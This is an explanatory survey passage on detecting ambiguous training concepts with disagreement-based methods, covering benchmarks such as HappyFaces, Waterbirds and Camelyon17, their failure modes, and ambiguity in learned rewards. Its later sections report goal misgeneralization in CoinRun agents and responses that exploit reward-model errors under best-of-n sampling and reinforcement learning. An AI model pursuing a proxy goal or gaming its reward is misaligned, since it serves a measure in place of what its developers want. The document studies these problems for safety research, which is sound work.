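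The same dataset name can refer to different data. Daniels and colleagues' CelebA-CC uses hair color and gender, while Lee and colleagues built four versions from other pairs of attributes, such as wavy hair and high cheekbones. MultiNLI also comes in two forms. The original sentence pairs have three labels (entailed, neutral and contradictory), and whether a pair contains a negation word can't predict all three. Daniels and colleagues merged the first two labels, which makes the correlation between negation and label complete but raises the accuracy of random guessing from 33% to 50%.

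### Scoring

Researchers usually report either average accuracy on test data with equal numbers of all four combinations, or accuracy on the combination where the classifier does worst. Benoit and colleagues used balanced test data whatever the mix rate of the unlabeled data. If the test data had a mix rate of 10%, a classifier that had learned only the ground would score 90% on animals. Worst-group accuracy is stricter than the balanced average. A classifier with accuracies of 100%, 100%, 90% and 40% on the four combinations averages 82.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%.

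Neither number shows whether the method also found the second concept. HappyFaces, which Aligned AI released in 2022, requires two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. It has two scores:

- **The lowest workable mix rate** is the lowest one at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test pictures right.
- **The area under the curve** is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method gets 1. It is unrelated to the AUC that measures how well a score ranks pictures.

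Aligned AI warns that an algorithm can be right 75% of the time while behaving mostly at random. The table shows why, on the assumption that both heads are right whenever the word and the expression match, as they do in half of the test pictures.

| What the heads do when word and expression conflict | Word accuracy | Expression accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go by the word | 100% | 50% | 75% |
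| Both guess | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One always answers "happy", the other "sad" | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One goes by the word, the other by the expression | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More generally, let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the shares of conflicting pictures on which heads 1 and 2 go by the word. If head 1 counts as the word classifier and head 2 as the expression classifier, their average accuracy is

$$\frac{3}{4}+\frac{w_1-w_2}{4}.$$

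The evaluator can match the heads to the concepts in whichever way scores higher, so the result always falls between 75% and 100%.

The two heads in the third row disagree on every conflicting picture, so their disagreement would flag exactly the pictures that a person needs to see. They still get the same score as two identical heads, because neither has learned the word or the expression. These scores measure how well a method recovers the planted concepts, which is harder than noticing that the labels are ambiguous.

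### Results on planted concepts

In 2022, Lee and colleagues tested the input-gradient method of Teney and colleagues on Waterbirds-CC. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble and 82.4% for DivDis.

The comparison disadvantages the input-gradient method, which its inventors had used with up to 96 models. The baseline also varies a lot. A single ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 7.0% in another of Lee and colleagues' experiments on the same data, and a similar network reached 30.1% in Benoit and colleagues' tests. But DivDis's lead of nearly 48 points over the ensemble is larger than this 23-point difference.

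Its lead on other data sets was less consistent. These are worst-group accuracies for the first concept in each pair:

| Intended concept and alternative | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
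| Heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Contradiction, negation word | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did worse than ordinary training when the intended concept was wavy hair, probably because wavy hair is easier to recognize than high cheekbones, so ordinary training happened to learn it. If the researchers had chosen high cheekbones as the intended concept, ordinary training would probably have done badly on the same pictures. Scoring both concepts, as in HappyFaces, keeps the result from depending on this choice.

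The best result on HappyFaces in 2022 came from Aligned AI's own method, then unpublished, which scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and had an area of 0.903. These scores are about 70% and 61% of the way from the 75% baseline to perfect. A method would also get an area of 0.903 if it stayed at the baseline below a mix rate of about 12% and was perfect above it.

The benchmark inspired a public contest, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023). Its main data set, human_age, contains CelebA photographs of young and old people with the word "young" or "old" written on them. The word matches the face in all 20,000 labeled pictures and in half of the roughly 70,000 unlabeled ones. DivDis, trained on a subset, got 64% of the unlabeled pictures right. A classifier that reads only the word would get 50%. If DivDis made no mistakes when word and face matched, its answer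 matched the face in only 28% of the conflicting pictures. On an easier set with hair color instead of age, it got 97% right.

The contest page lists the winners but not their scores. The contest also measured something different from HappyFaces, since only age counted. Participants could upload several sets of predictions and see which did better, so they could tell from the leaderboard which concept was intended. In 2025, Daniels and colleagues, including three of the creators of HappyFaces, tested ACE on six other confounded data sets, so their results don't include a newer HappyFaces score either.

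### Natural shifts

Success with planted concepts is more convincing if a method also works on changes that nobody designed. Camelyon17 consists of small images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to recognize tumors in images from a new hospital. DivDis was right 90.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues compared it with five earlier methods that also used unlabeled images, and the best of these reached 86.7%.

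D-BAT reached 93.1% when its unlabeled images came from the test hospital, and 88.8% when they came from the validation hospital. DivDis also used the unlabeled validation images, so 88.8% is the fairer figure to compare with its result, and the gap between the two is too small to favor either method. Pagliardini and colleagues got 80.3% with ordinary training.

These results show that training predictors to disagree can produce a more robust classifier. They are poor evidence about whether it can detect ambiguity, because Camelyon17 has no ground-truth labels for a second concept. The better head's accuracy is compatible with one head having learned about the tumor and the other about a hospital's staining method, or with both having learned slightly different versions of the same concept.

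Chest X-rays come closer to a natural test in which the alternative concept, a chest drain, is known. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis to recognize a collapsed lung, using unlabeled images, half of which showed a drain. Its AUC for patients without a drain was 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ordinary training. The gain was much smaller than on Waterbirds-CC. The X-ray training data already included exceptions to the link between drains and collapsed lungs, and a collapsed lung is difficult to see even without a drain.

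### Is HappyFaces a clustering task?

A commenter addressed as Koen, writing under Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, objected that HappyFaces seemed to be less about unfamiliar inputs than about *clustering*, which means sorting unlabeled data into groups of similar items. The comment outlined a simple baseline:

1. Sort the unlabeled pictures into four clusters.
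2. Use the labeled pictures to find the cluster that matches "happy" (A) and the one that matches "sad" (B).
3. Call the other two clusters C and D. Build one classifier that labels A and C "happy" and B and D "sad", and another that labels A and D "happy" and B and C "sad".

This gives a perfect score if the clusters are the four combinations of word and expression. Suppose C contains unsmiling faces with the word HAPPY, and D contains smiling faces with SAD. The first classifier then uses the word and the second uses the expression. The baseline needs no labels for C and D because it assumes that exactly one of them is "happy" under each concept.

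The commenter did not expect this to win, since the first step ignores the labeled pictures, and suggested that clustering methods that use both kinds of data would do better. Low mix rates are also a problem. A standard clustering method, k-means, chooses groups to minimize the sum of squared distances from the pictures to the centers of their groups. If a feature has two values a distance $d$ apart, and a share $p$ of the pictures has one of them, failing to separate the values adds an average of $p(1-p)d^2$ per picture to this sum.

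Suppose k-means has already separated the two words and can split each group once more. At a mix rate of 10%, a tenth of the faces with each word have the conflicting expression, so ignoring the expression adds $0.09\,d^2$ to the mean squared error, where $d$ is the size of the difference between expressions. If half the pictures are brightly lit, ignoring the lighting adds $0.25\,d^2$, where $d$ is now the size of the lighting difference. K-means will therefore split the pictures by lighting even if the lighting difference is only a little over 60% as large as the expression difference. At a mix rate of 50%, the lighting difference would have to be larger than the expression difference.

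So the objection is strongest at high mix rates and with features that already separate the four combinations well. ACE also uses gaps between clusters, so a clustering baseline would show how much ACE's disagreement loss adds. But clustering can't replace a detector, because k-means returns four clusters whether or not any words and expressions conflict.

Aligned AI replied that it intended HappyFaces as a toy model of monitoring in deployment, where a tool would automatically detect that two features no longer matched and help engineers who know the product.

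### What the tests leave out

In deployment, a tool wouldn't know how many concepts to look for. Nearly all of these tests have exactly two planted concepts, and researchers train two heads because they know this. One exception is a set of pictures made from four blocks that each predict the label. DivDis's best accuracy on the second-easiest block rose from 66.5% with two heads to 75.1% with four. On the hardest block, a small photograph, four heads reached only 53.4%. Guessing gives 50%, and the paper's upper bound for that block is 68.7%.

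Participants also know what the concepts are. Another commenter asked how to stop people from training one classifier on the lower part of each HappyFaces picture, where the word is, and another on the upper part. One reply called this cheating because it relies on human knowledge of the features. Koen pointed out that a customer buying a safety system would want it to include such knowledge. The 2023 contest banned labeling by hand but allowed networks pretrained on ImageNet. A reader of EffiSciences' announcement asked whether selecting the parts of such a network that respond to faces would break the rule.

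Daniels and colleagues used test labels to decide which head counted as which concept. This is a minor advantage if the heads have learned the two concepts cleanly, since a person could match heads to concepts by looking at a few disputed pictures. It matters more if the heads have learned mixtures, because using the labels still matches each head to a concept, while a person looking at the pictures might not recognize any pattern.

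None of these scores measures false alarms, which is the most serious omission for a detector. The HappyFaces curve starts at a mix rate of 0%, where the unlabeled pictures contain no conflicts and a good detector would report no ambiguity, but the score is still the accuracy of two classifiers. A method could therefore report ambiguity in every data set without lowering its score.

### A fairer detection test

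A detection test should therefore include unlabeled sets that ought not to raise an alarm. With the labeled HappyFaces pictures as training data, it could use these:

| Unlabeled pictures | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Word and expression match, as in training | no alarm |
| They match, but the photographs are black and white | no alarm |
| They match, but many faces are badly blurred | no alarm |
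| They conflict in 1%, 5% or 10% of pictures | alarm |
| They conflict in 5%, and another 20% are black and white | alarm, but only the conflicting pictures flagged |

The developers would have to fix their thresholds before seeing the answer key, and the test would report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately. For the last row, it could also report how well the detector ranks conflicting pictures above black-and-white ones. A detector that measures only novelty might do no better than guessing at this ranking.

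Researchers often repeat an experiment with three random seeds, but that is too few to measure a detector's false alarm rate. If three control runs produce no alarms, the rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 control runs with no alarms.

Some alarms on the control sets might be justified. For example, "smiling" and "showing teeth" could both fit the labeled faces but conflict on some unlabeled ones, even though nobody planted that pair, so someone would have to look at the flagged pictures before counting an alarm as false. It would also help to vary the number of planted concepts between one and four without telling participants the number.

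Evaluations should also account for how common ambiguity is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of ambiguous batches and raises false alarms on 10% of the others. If half the batches are ambiguous, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only 10% of batches are ambiguous, just half of its alarms are correct.

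## How disagreement-based detection fails

To fix a detector, a developer has to know why it fails as well as how often. In a *false alarm*, the predictors disagree although no meaningful concept is in doubt. In a *miss*, they agree although a meaningful concept is in doubt. In a *wrong pair*, the labels are ambiguous and the predictors disagree, but none has learned the concept the developers intended.

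### False alarms

The training losses reward heads for fitting the source labels and for disagreeing on target pictures, but they don't require the disagreement to be about the label. Heads can therefore do well on the source data and disagree because of unrelated features. Daniels and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of their method, ACE.

Suppose the deployment camera has one pixel that is always bright, and that pixel is dark in every source picture. One head could label every picture by the animal in it, while another does the same when the pixel is dark but reverses the label when it is bright. Both heads label every source picture correctly, yet they disagree about every target picture, including the cows on grass.

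Networks can learn very narrow rules. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) labeled pictures by whether the green value of one fixed pixel was above a threshold. A person comparing the two classes would probably see no pattern, but a network trained on these labels classified 96% of new pictures correctly. Its accuracy hardly changed when they replaced all the other pixels with noise.

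The symptom is a set of disputed pictures that look ordinary or share something irrelevant, such as a camera, a date or a hospital. File records can reveal a shared property that isn't visible in the pictures. Some shared properties can be harder to interpret. Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron, their test for harmful shifts, quickly raises an alarm when a model trained on light-skinned celebrities receives pictures of people with darker skin. The alarm doesn't show whether the label is in doubt for these people or the critics found an easy way to tell the two groups apart. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that relying on such alarms could deprive people of a useful model.

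The best remedy for an unrelated feature is usually to label some ordinary pictures that have it and add them to the training data. A few dozen pictures of cows on grass from the new camera are easy to label, and a head that reverses its answers for that camera would then get them wrong in training.

Daniels and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no labels, which is to penalize differences between the source and target data in the network's features. They haven't tested it, and whether it would help depends on how one measures the difference. Let the animal and the ground each be 1 or −1, as before, and let a third feature be −1 for the old camera and 1 for the new one. At a mix rate of 10% and with balanced labels, the features compare like this:

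| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the animal feature | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the ground feature | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the camera feature | −1 | 1 |
| Covariance of animal and ground | 1 | 0.8 |

A penalty on differences between averages would discourage the network from encoding the camera without affecting how it encodes the animal or the ground. A penalty on differences in covariance, another established choice, would not respond to the camera, which doesn't vary within either data set, but the network could lower the penalty by dropping the animal or the ground. The second head would then have no feature on which to disagree with the first, so the method would miss the ambiguity instead of raising a false alarm. Any penalty that compares the complete distributions has the same problem, because cows on sand are themselves a difference between source and target.

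Target data can also be harder than the source data without being ambiguous. Suppose two heads both classify pictures by the animal and make independent mistakes. If each is right on about 99% of source pictures, they disagree on about 2% of them (2 × 0.99 × 0.01). If each is right on 80% of pictures taken at dusk, they disagree on 32% of those. In a thousand dusk pictures, that makes 320 disagreements, over three times the number of real conflicts in the usual target set.

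Daniels and colleagues raise this concern about a test in which all the unlabeled examples were harder than the labeled ones. Some of Detectron's alarms on CIFAR-10.1 may have the same cause. Its images closely resemble the original CIFAR-10 images, and nobody had deliberately added a second concept, but the classifier was less accurate on them.

Training again with a different seed helps identify random mistakes. If errors were independent, the heads in the second run would disagree on only about 32% of the dusk pictures that the heads in the first run disagreed on. If both runs found the animal rule and the ground rule, the disagreements would fall on nearly the same pictures. In practice, the overlap will be higher than 32% even for mistakes, because networks tend to fail on the same difficult pictures. A high overlap doesn't prove that a concept is meaningful either, since separately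 trained networks agree about 98% of the time on the single-pixel rule. If the pictures are simply hard, labeling some of them and adding them to the source data makes both heads more accurate and reduces the disagreements.

Training critics for too long also causes failure, because they then contradict the classifier on nearly every input, whether or not the data have shifted. The high disagreement rate looks like strong evidence of a shift unless the test includes a comparison run on source data. That run gives the same rate, so the test detects nothing. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained critics on samples of 100 pictures, the gap between disagreement on shifted and unshifted pictures was largest after about 50 training steps. They suggest fixing the amount of training so that critics contradict the classifier on about half of the unseen source pictures.

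### Misses

When the detector misses an ambiguity, the result looks the same as if there were none, because the predictors agree. One cause is a bias that all the predictors share, such as a bias toward the ground because it fills more of the picture. The predictors may also use features that leave out the intended concept, or be too simple to express it.

A shared bias can also lead developers to label the wrong inputs. Many active learning methods request labels for the inputs a model is least confident about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails if the model has learned a spurious feature, because it can then be highly confident about inputs it gets wrong.

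The logistic regression from earlier behaves this way. It gives a cow on grass a score of 5, of which 4.5 comes from the ground and 0.5 from the animal. It classifies a cow on sand as a camel with 98.2% confidence. If blur halves both feature values of a cow on grass, the score falls to 2.5 and the confidence to 92.4%. A developer who sends the least certain pictures to a person would therefore send the blurred cow, whose label nobody disputes, before the cow on sand.

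The detector's output doesn't reveal when it has missed something, so developers have to label some pictures on which the predictors agree. A confident mistake shared by all the predictors is a strong sign of a miss. If 10% of the target pictures are cross-type and every predictor classifies by the ground, labeling 30 randomly chosen pictures has a 96% chance of revealing at least one such mistake.

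The remedy depends on whether the network's features contain the missing concept. A developer who suspects the ground can fit a simple classifier to those features, using a few labeled cross-type pictures, and test whether it recognizes the animal in other cross-type pictures. If it does, the features contained the evidence but the heads didn't use it, so a stronger disagreement loss or a better guess at the mix rate may be enough. Otherwise, the developer probably needs a different pretrained network. When nobody suspects a particular feature, the best option is to collect data under deliberately different conditions, since Zhou and colleagues found that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

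### Wrong pairs

When the intended concept is missing from the candidates, people may recognize a clear pattern in the disputed pictures and still have no right answer to choose. As described earlier, Benoit and colleagues prove that demanding disagreement can't rule this out. Their Proposition 2 says that for $N$ target pictures and two labels, $2N-1$ predictors can all fit the source labels and agree with one another on at most half of the target pictures, without any of them being right about more than half. The construction works, for example, whenever $N$ is a power of two. Suppose the target set consists of four camels on grass. With 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", the true labels are 0000, and the seven predictors could give these labels:

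1111, 0101, 1010, 0011, 1100, 0110, 1001.

The first is the ground rule, which gets all four pictures wrong. Each of the other six gets two right, so no member of the set does better than chance. The set is still as diverse as the proposition requires, because any two members agree on either two pictures or none.

The same construction works whatever the true labels are, because reversing one picture's label in every labeling doesn't change how often two labelings agree. Reversing the labels of the first two pictures turns this list into the earlier one for two cows on sand and two camels on grass. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for more than two labels. With three labels and nine pictures, there are 26 predictors that each get at most a third of the pictures right.

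Diversity guarantees nothing here because a loss that measures only agreement on the target pictures can't distinguish the true labeling from the others. Together with 0000, the list has eight labelings. Each is the exact opposite of one other and agrees with the remaining six on half the pictures. The extra term in DivDis that keeps label proportions balanced would even penalize 0000, since it labels none of the pictures as cows.

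D-BAT, which rewards complete disagreement, has a similar problem. Four pictures allow 16 labelings, which form eight pairs of opposites, and only one pair contains the correct labeling. With 100 cross-type pictures, there are $2^{99}$ such pairs. D-BAT finds the right pair if its first model consistently labels by the ground, giving 1111, because the opposite is 0000. If the first model gives 0011, the opposite is 1100, and both labelings are wrong about two pictures.

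If any two predictors in a set agree on at most half the pictures, a large enough set must include at least one that does better than chance, though perhaps only slightly. An eighth predictor that met this condition when added to the seven would have to give the true labels. For 100 pictures, results from coding theory imply that a set of 200 must include at least one predictor that is right about more than half of them, but it might be right about only 51.

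A developer can detect a wrong pair more quickly with labels, but one label is not enough. If a person labels the first picture "camel", three of the seven labelings still fit, and all three are wrong. If the person also labels the second and third pictures "camel", none fit. The sign of a wrong pair is that every head eventually fails to match a label. The developer should then stop choosing between the heads, add the labels to the training data, and ask people which concept the candidates missed.

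### Training more predictors

Benoit and colleagues tested whether a larger set of predictors is more likely to include the intended concept. They used the second-best pretrained network for each method and task, to see whether more predictors could make up for a worse network. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of the best predictor in each set on the fully confounded Waterbirds data.

| | 2 predictors | 3 | 4 | 5 |
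|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

The first row doesn't change because D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models were all worse than its second, at about 45%. The differences in the DivDis row for Waterbirds are well within the variation between runs. In every case, the best pretrained network with two predictors did better than the second-best network with five.

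Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds, using the network that had worked best there, and the accuracy of the best head fell as the number of heads grew. Their preliminary explanation is that DivDis averages its disagreement loss over all pairs of heads. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads that share 1 bit of information add only about 0.0005 bits to the average. They suggest using the loss of the worst pair instead, so that the same two heads would add a full bit to the loss.

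These results do not show that two predictors are always enough. Waterbirds has only two planted concepts, and in Lee and colleagues' test with four concepts, going from two heads to four helped with one of the harder concepts. Extra heads are most likely to help when the data contain more concepts and the network's features can express them.

### Do networks prefer meaningful rules?

One defense of these methods is that real networks don't arrive at labelings at random. Training favors simple rules, and Daniels and colleagues argue that the boundaries of human concepts tend to lie in regions where data are sparse, where ACE's boundaries also tend to fall.

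This rules out many bad candidates. Suppose the first two camels on grass are nearly identical close-ups and the last two are nearly identical distant shots. A predictor that gives similar pictures the same label can produce only 0000, 1111, 0011 or 1100, so 12 of the 16 possible labelings disappear. But 0011 remains, and on these pictures it matches the simple rule of answering "cow" if the animal is far away.

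Benoit and colleagues' experiments support the first part of the reply. They used an agreement score, which is high for rules that separately trained networks learn alike. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the score was 0.83 for the intended labels, 0.82 for the rule D-BAT found, 0.81 for the rule DivDis found, and 0.63 for arbitrary labels on the target pictures. So both methods found orderly rules, but they classified only 60.1% (D-BAT) and 57.3% (DivDis) of the test pictures correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The mix rate was 50%, which should have suited DivDis. Two other architectures gave similar results.

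The intended rule in this test was arguably unnatural, because it put a mixture such as airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer in one class. But that doesn't explain the similar results on Waterbirds without pretraining, where the intended concept was the kind of bird.

In the search of CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier, Atanov and colleagues found 32 orderly rules for dividing the pictures in two. Networks learned these rules about as reliably as human categories, although any two of the rules agreed on only about half the pictures. Some seemed to depend on color, such as blue sky or water against orange. Even a network with random weights produced a labeling that other networks could learn reliably.

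Atanov and colleagues used a random network's labels to split the CelebA photographs. In the training pictures, the random network's label always matched whether the person had blond hair, and in the test pictures it never did. Networks trained on this split predicted hair color in the test pictures with 42% accuracy, compared with 94% when the split was random. They had often followed a rule with no apparent human meaning, even though hair color fit the training labels just as well. Atanov and colleagues arranged this coincidence deliberately, but the result shows that a preference for learnable rules doesn't always lead networks to meaningful ones.

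Pretraining can bring the divisions a network learns closer to human categories. Atanov and colleagues found more of these human-like divisions, such as vehicles against varied backgrounds, when they based their search on a network that had learned to ignore changes in color. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest when the training already favors the kind of concept the developers want.

### Checks to run

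The most useful check is a control run on target data known to be unambiguous. A person selects deployment pictures that every known candidate labels the same way, such as cows on grass and camels on sand, taken with the new cameras in the usual weather and light. The developer then trains new heads with these pictures as the unlabeled data and the same settings as the real run. Detectron's comparison runs use held-back source pictures, so they can't show whether new cameras or poor light alone can cause an alarm.

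It is worth running both controls. With invented disagreement rates, the results could be read like this:

| Held-back source | Unambiguous target | All target data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 11% | the concepts conflict |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | harder pictures or an unrelated feature |
| 95% | 96% | 97% | too much training |
| 2% | 3% | 3% | no conflict in this batch, or a miss |

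One control run is too few because the disagreement rates vary. If the developer runs 19 controls, each on a different sample of the same size as the real batch, and there is no real difference, the real batch has a 1 in 20 chance of showing more disagreement than all of them. ACE forces the heads to disagree on a fixed share of pictures, so with ACE the developer should compare the disagreement losses instead of the rates.

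High disagreement on the unambiguous pictures is not always a false alarm. The person who selected them could consider only concepts that someone had already thought of, so a clear pattern among the pictures with high disagreement may reveal another candidate concept.

The developer can plant a conflict to interpret the last row of the table. For example, they could add a small gray square to every cow in the source data and to no camels, so that "has a square" fits all the labels. In the unambiguous target pictures, they would add the square to every cow and to one camel in five. If half the target pictures show camels, the mix rate is 10%. A detector that doesn't flag the marked camels could easily have missed a real conflict too. If it does flag them, the developer can repeat the test with fainter squares to see how subtle a feature the detector can detect.

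## Detecting ambiguity in learned rewards

A *reward function* scores situations or actions. It is usually used to train an *agent*, a system that learns to act in ways that score highly. The agent's behavior then determines which situations occur, whereas a classifier has no influence on which pictures people give it. If two candidate rewards fit the training data, the agent may rarely enter situations where the two differ, or training may drive it into exactly those situations. Unlabeled data collected before the agent is trained can therefore be a poor guide to how often the candidates will conflict.

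### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

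The training had produced two unintended goals, one in the network that chose the actions (the actor) and one in the network that estimated how much reward would follow (the critic). The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, away from where the critic's estimates were highest. Comparing an actor with its critic could therefore reveal some ambiguity without extra training, but here neither network had learned to value the coin.

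Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, as counterexamples, made the agents much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to generalize to coins anywhere. Someone must already have noticed that the coin's position matters to use either remedy.

A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the cow on sand example. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the developers cared about the shape rather than the color.

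### How optimization finds rare conflicts

Language models have a similar problem. Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to improve the language model. The simplest way is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose that one response in a thousand exploits an error in the reward model and therefore gets a higher score than any normal response. The chance that best-of-n returns such a response is $1-0.999^n$:

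| Responses generated | Chance of returning an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 12,500 | over 99.99% |

A developer who had reviewed 300 ordinary responses beforehand would have had a 74% chance of seeing no exploit. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring responses more common. A mix rate estimated before training can be far too low by the end, so developers have to repeat the check on the agent's current output.

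### Aligned AI's result on CoinRun

In 2023, Aligned AI announced in a press release that it was the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark, with an agent that pursued the moved coin without new reward information. The company gives its technical account in Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), *CoinRun*.

After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly going right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE, the company's disagreement method, used these images to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then compare a high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the coin. Finally, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The company tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

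| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The press release doesn't mention the person's choice. In *Fortune*, Kahn (2023) describes ACE as testing which hypothesis best explains the new data. But levels without rewards can't show which reward the developers intended, and in the technical account a person chooses it. Without that choice, the agent pursued both candidate rewards and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Pursuing both works when an agent can satisfy both rewards, but it wouldn't help an agent that had to choose between the yellow gem and the red line.

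With 50,000 levels, the random choice of test levels accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues give one figure per agent, which doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. The ACE agent also had extra practice on levels with moved coins. Giving the ordinary agent the same practice, with "go right" as its reward, would show how much the practice contributed. The best evidence that the goal changed is a level in which the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

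### Inverse reward design

Hand-written reward functions can also be ambiguous. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as its definition. In the paper's example, a designer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the terrain in deployment is lava, which the designer never considered.

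Let $\phi(\xi)$ count how often a path $\xi$ visits each kind of terrain, so that a reward with weights $w$ gives the path a score of $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$. The method assumes that designers tend to write weights $\tilde w$ that lead to good behavior in the training environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $w^*$ is what the designer really wants, $\tilde\phi$ is the average count when the robot follows $\tilde w$ in training, and $\beta$ is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over $w^*$. Since the training map has no lava, the lava count is zero whatever the designer writes, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava's weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava's weight is the same as its prior.

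The robot then has to plan under this uncertainty. The paper uses weights of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Suppose the robot has ten steps and can wait on the target once it arrives. A shortcut takes three steps on dirt and one on lava, leaving six on the target. A detour takes six steps on dirt, leaving four on the target.

| Weight of lava | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
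| −3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| Average | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Worst case | 3.3 | 4.6 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a weight of zero and uses the shortcut. So does a robot that averages over the candidates. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the distribution for this kind of planning.

The robot avoids lava here only because lava is new. It would also avoid a pot of gold, as they acknowledge, so this version works more like a novelty detector. A second version involves real ambiguity. The robot has two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly in training, but in deployment one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A reward based on the first sensor gives lava −0.2, and an equally plausible one based on the second gives it 1. Both rewards give the real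 target 1, so the worst-case planner goes there.

In both versions, simulated robots using the method entered lava less often than those using literal planning. The method also worked when the robot had no lava feature and only 50 raw measurements for each cell. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and inference requires solving a planning problem, which is slow in complex environments.

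Comparing worst cases also requires a common zero point. Suppose one candidate gives two routes scores of 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 3. The worst cases are 1 and 3, so the robot takes the second route. Adding 10 to both of the second candidate's scores doesn't change its ranking of the routes, but the worst cases become 5 and 4, so the robot takes the first route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the score of the average behavior in training to zero. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with a reference point as an option.

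### Ensembles of reward models

The same problem arises with several reward models. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers response $y_2$ to $y_1$, given a prompt $x$, is

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

The training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so each model could add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) makes the models' scores comparable by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards toward zero.

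They then tested whether reward models that do equally well on held-out data disagree when used. For each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times per task. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Some of those choices may have been near ties, but models with other pretraining seeds also gave the chosen summaries clearly lower scores. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

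Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used such disagreement to make training more cautious. They compared the average score of five reward models with the lowest score, and with the average minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. With invented scores and $\lambda = 0.5$, these work as follows:

| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
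|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits one model's error | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.68 |
| Exploits a shared error | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

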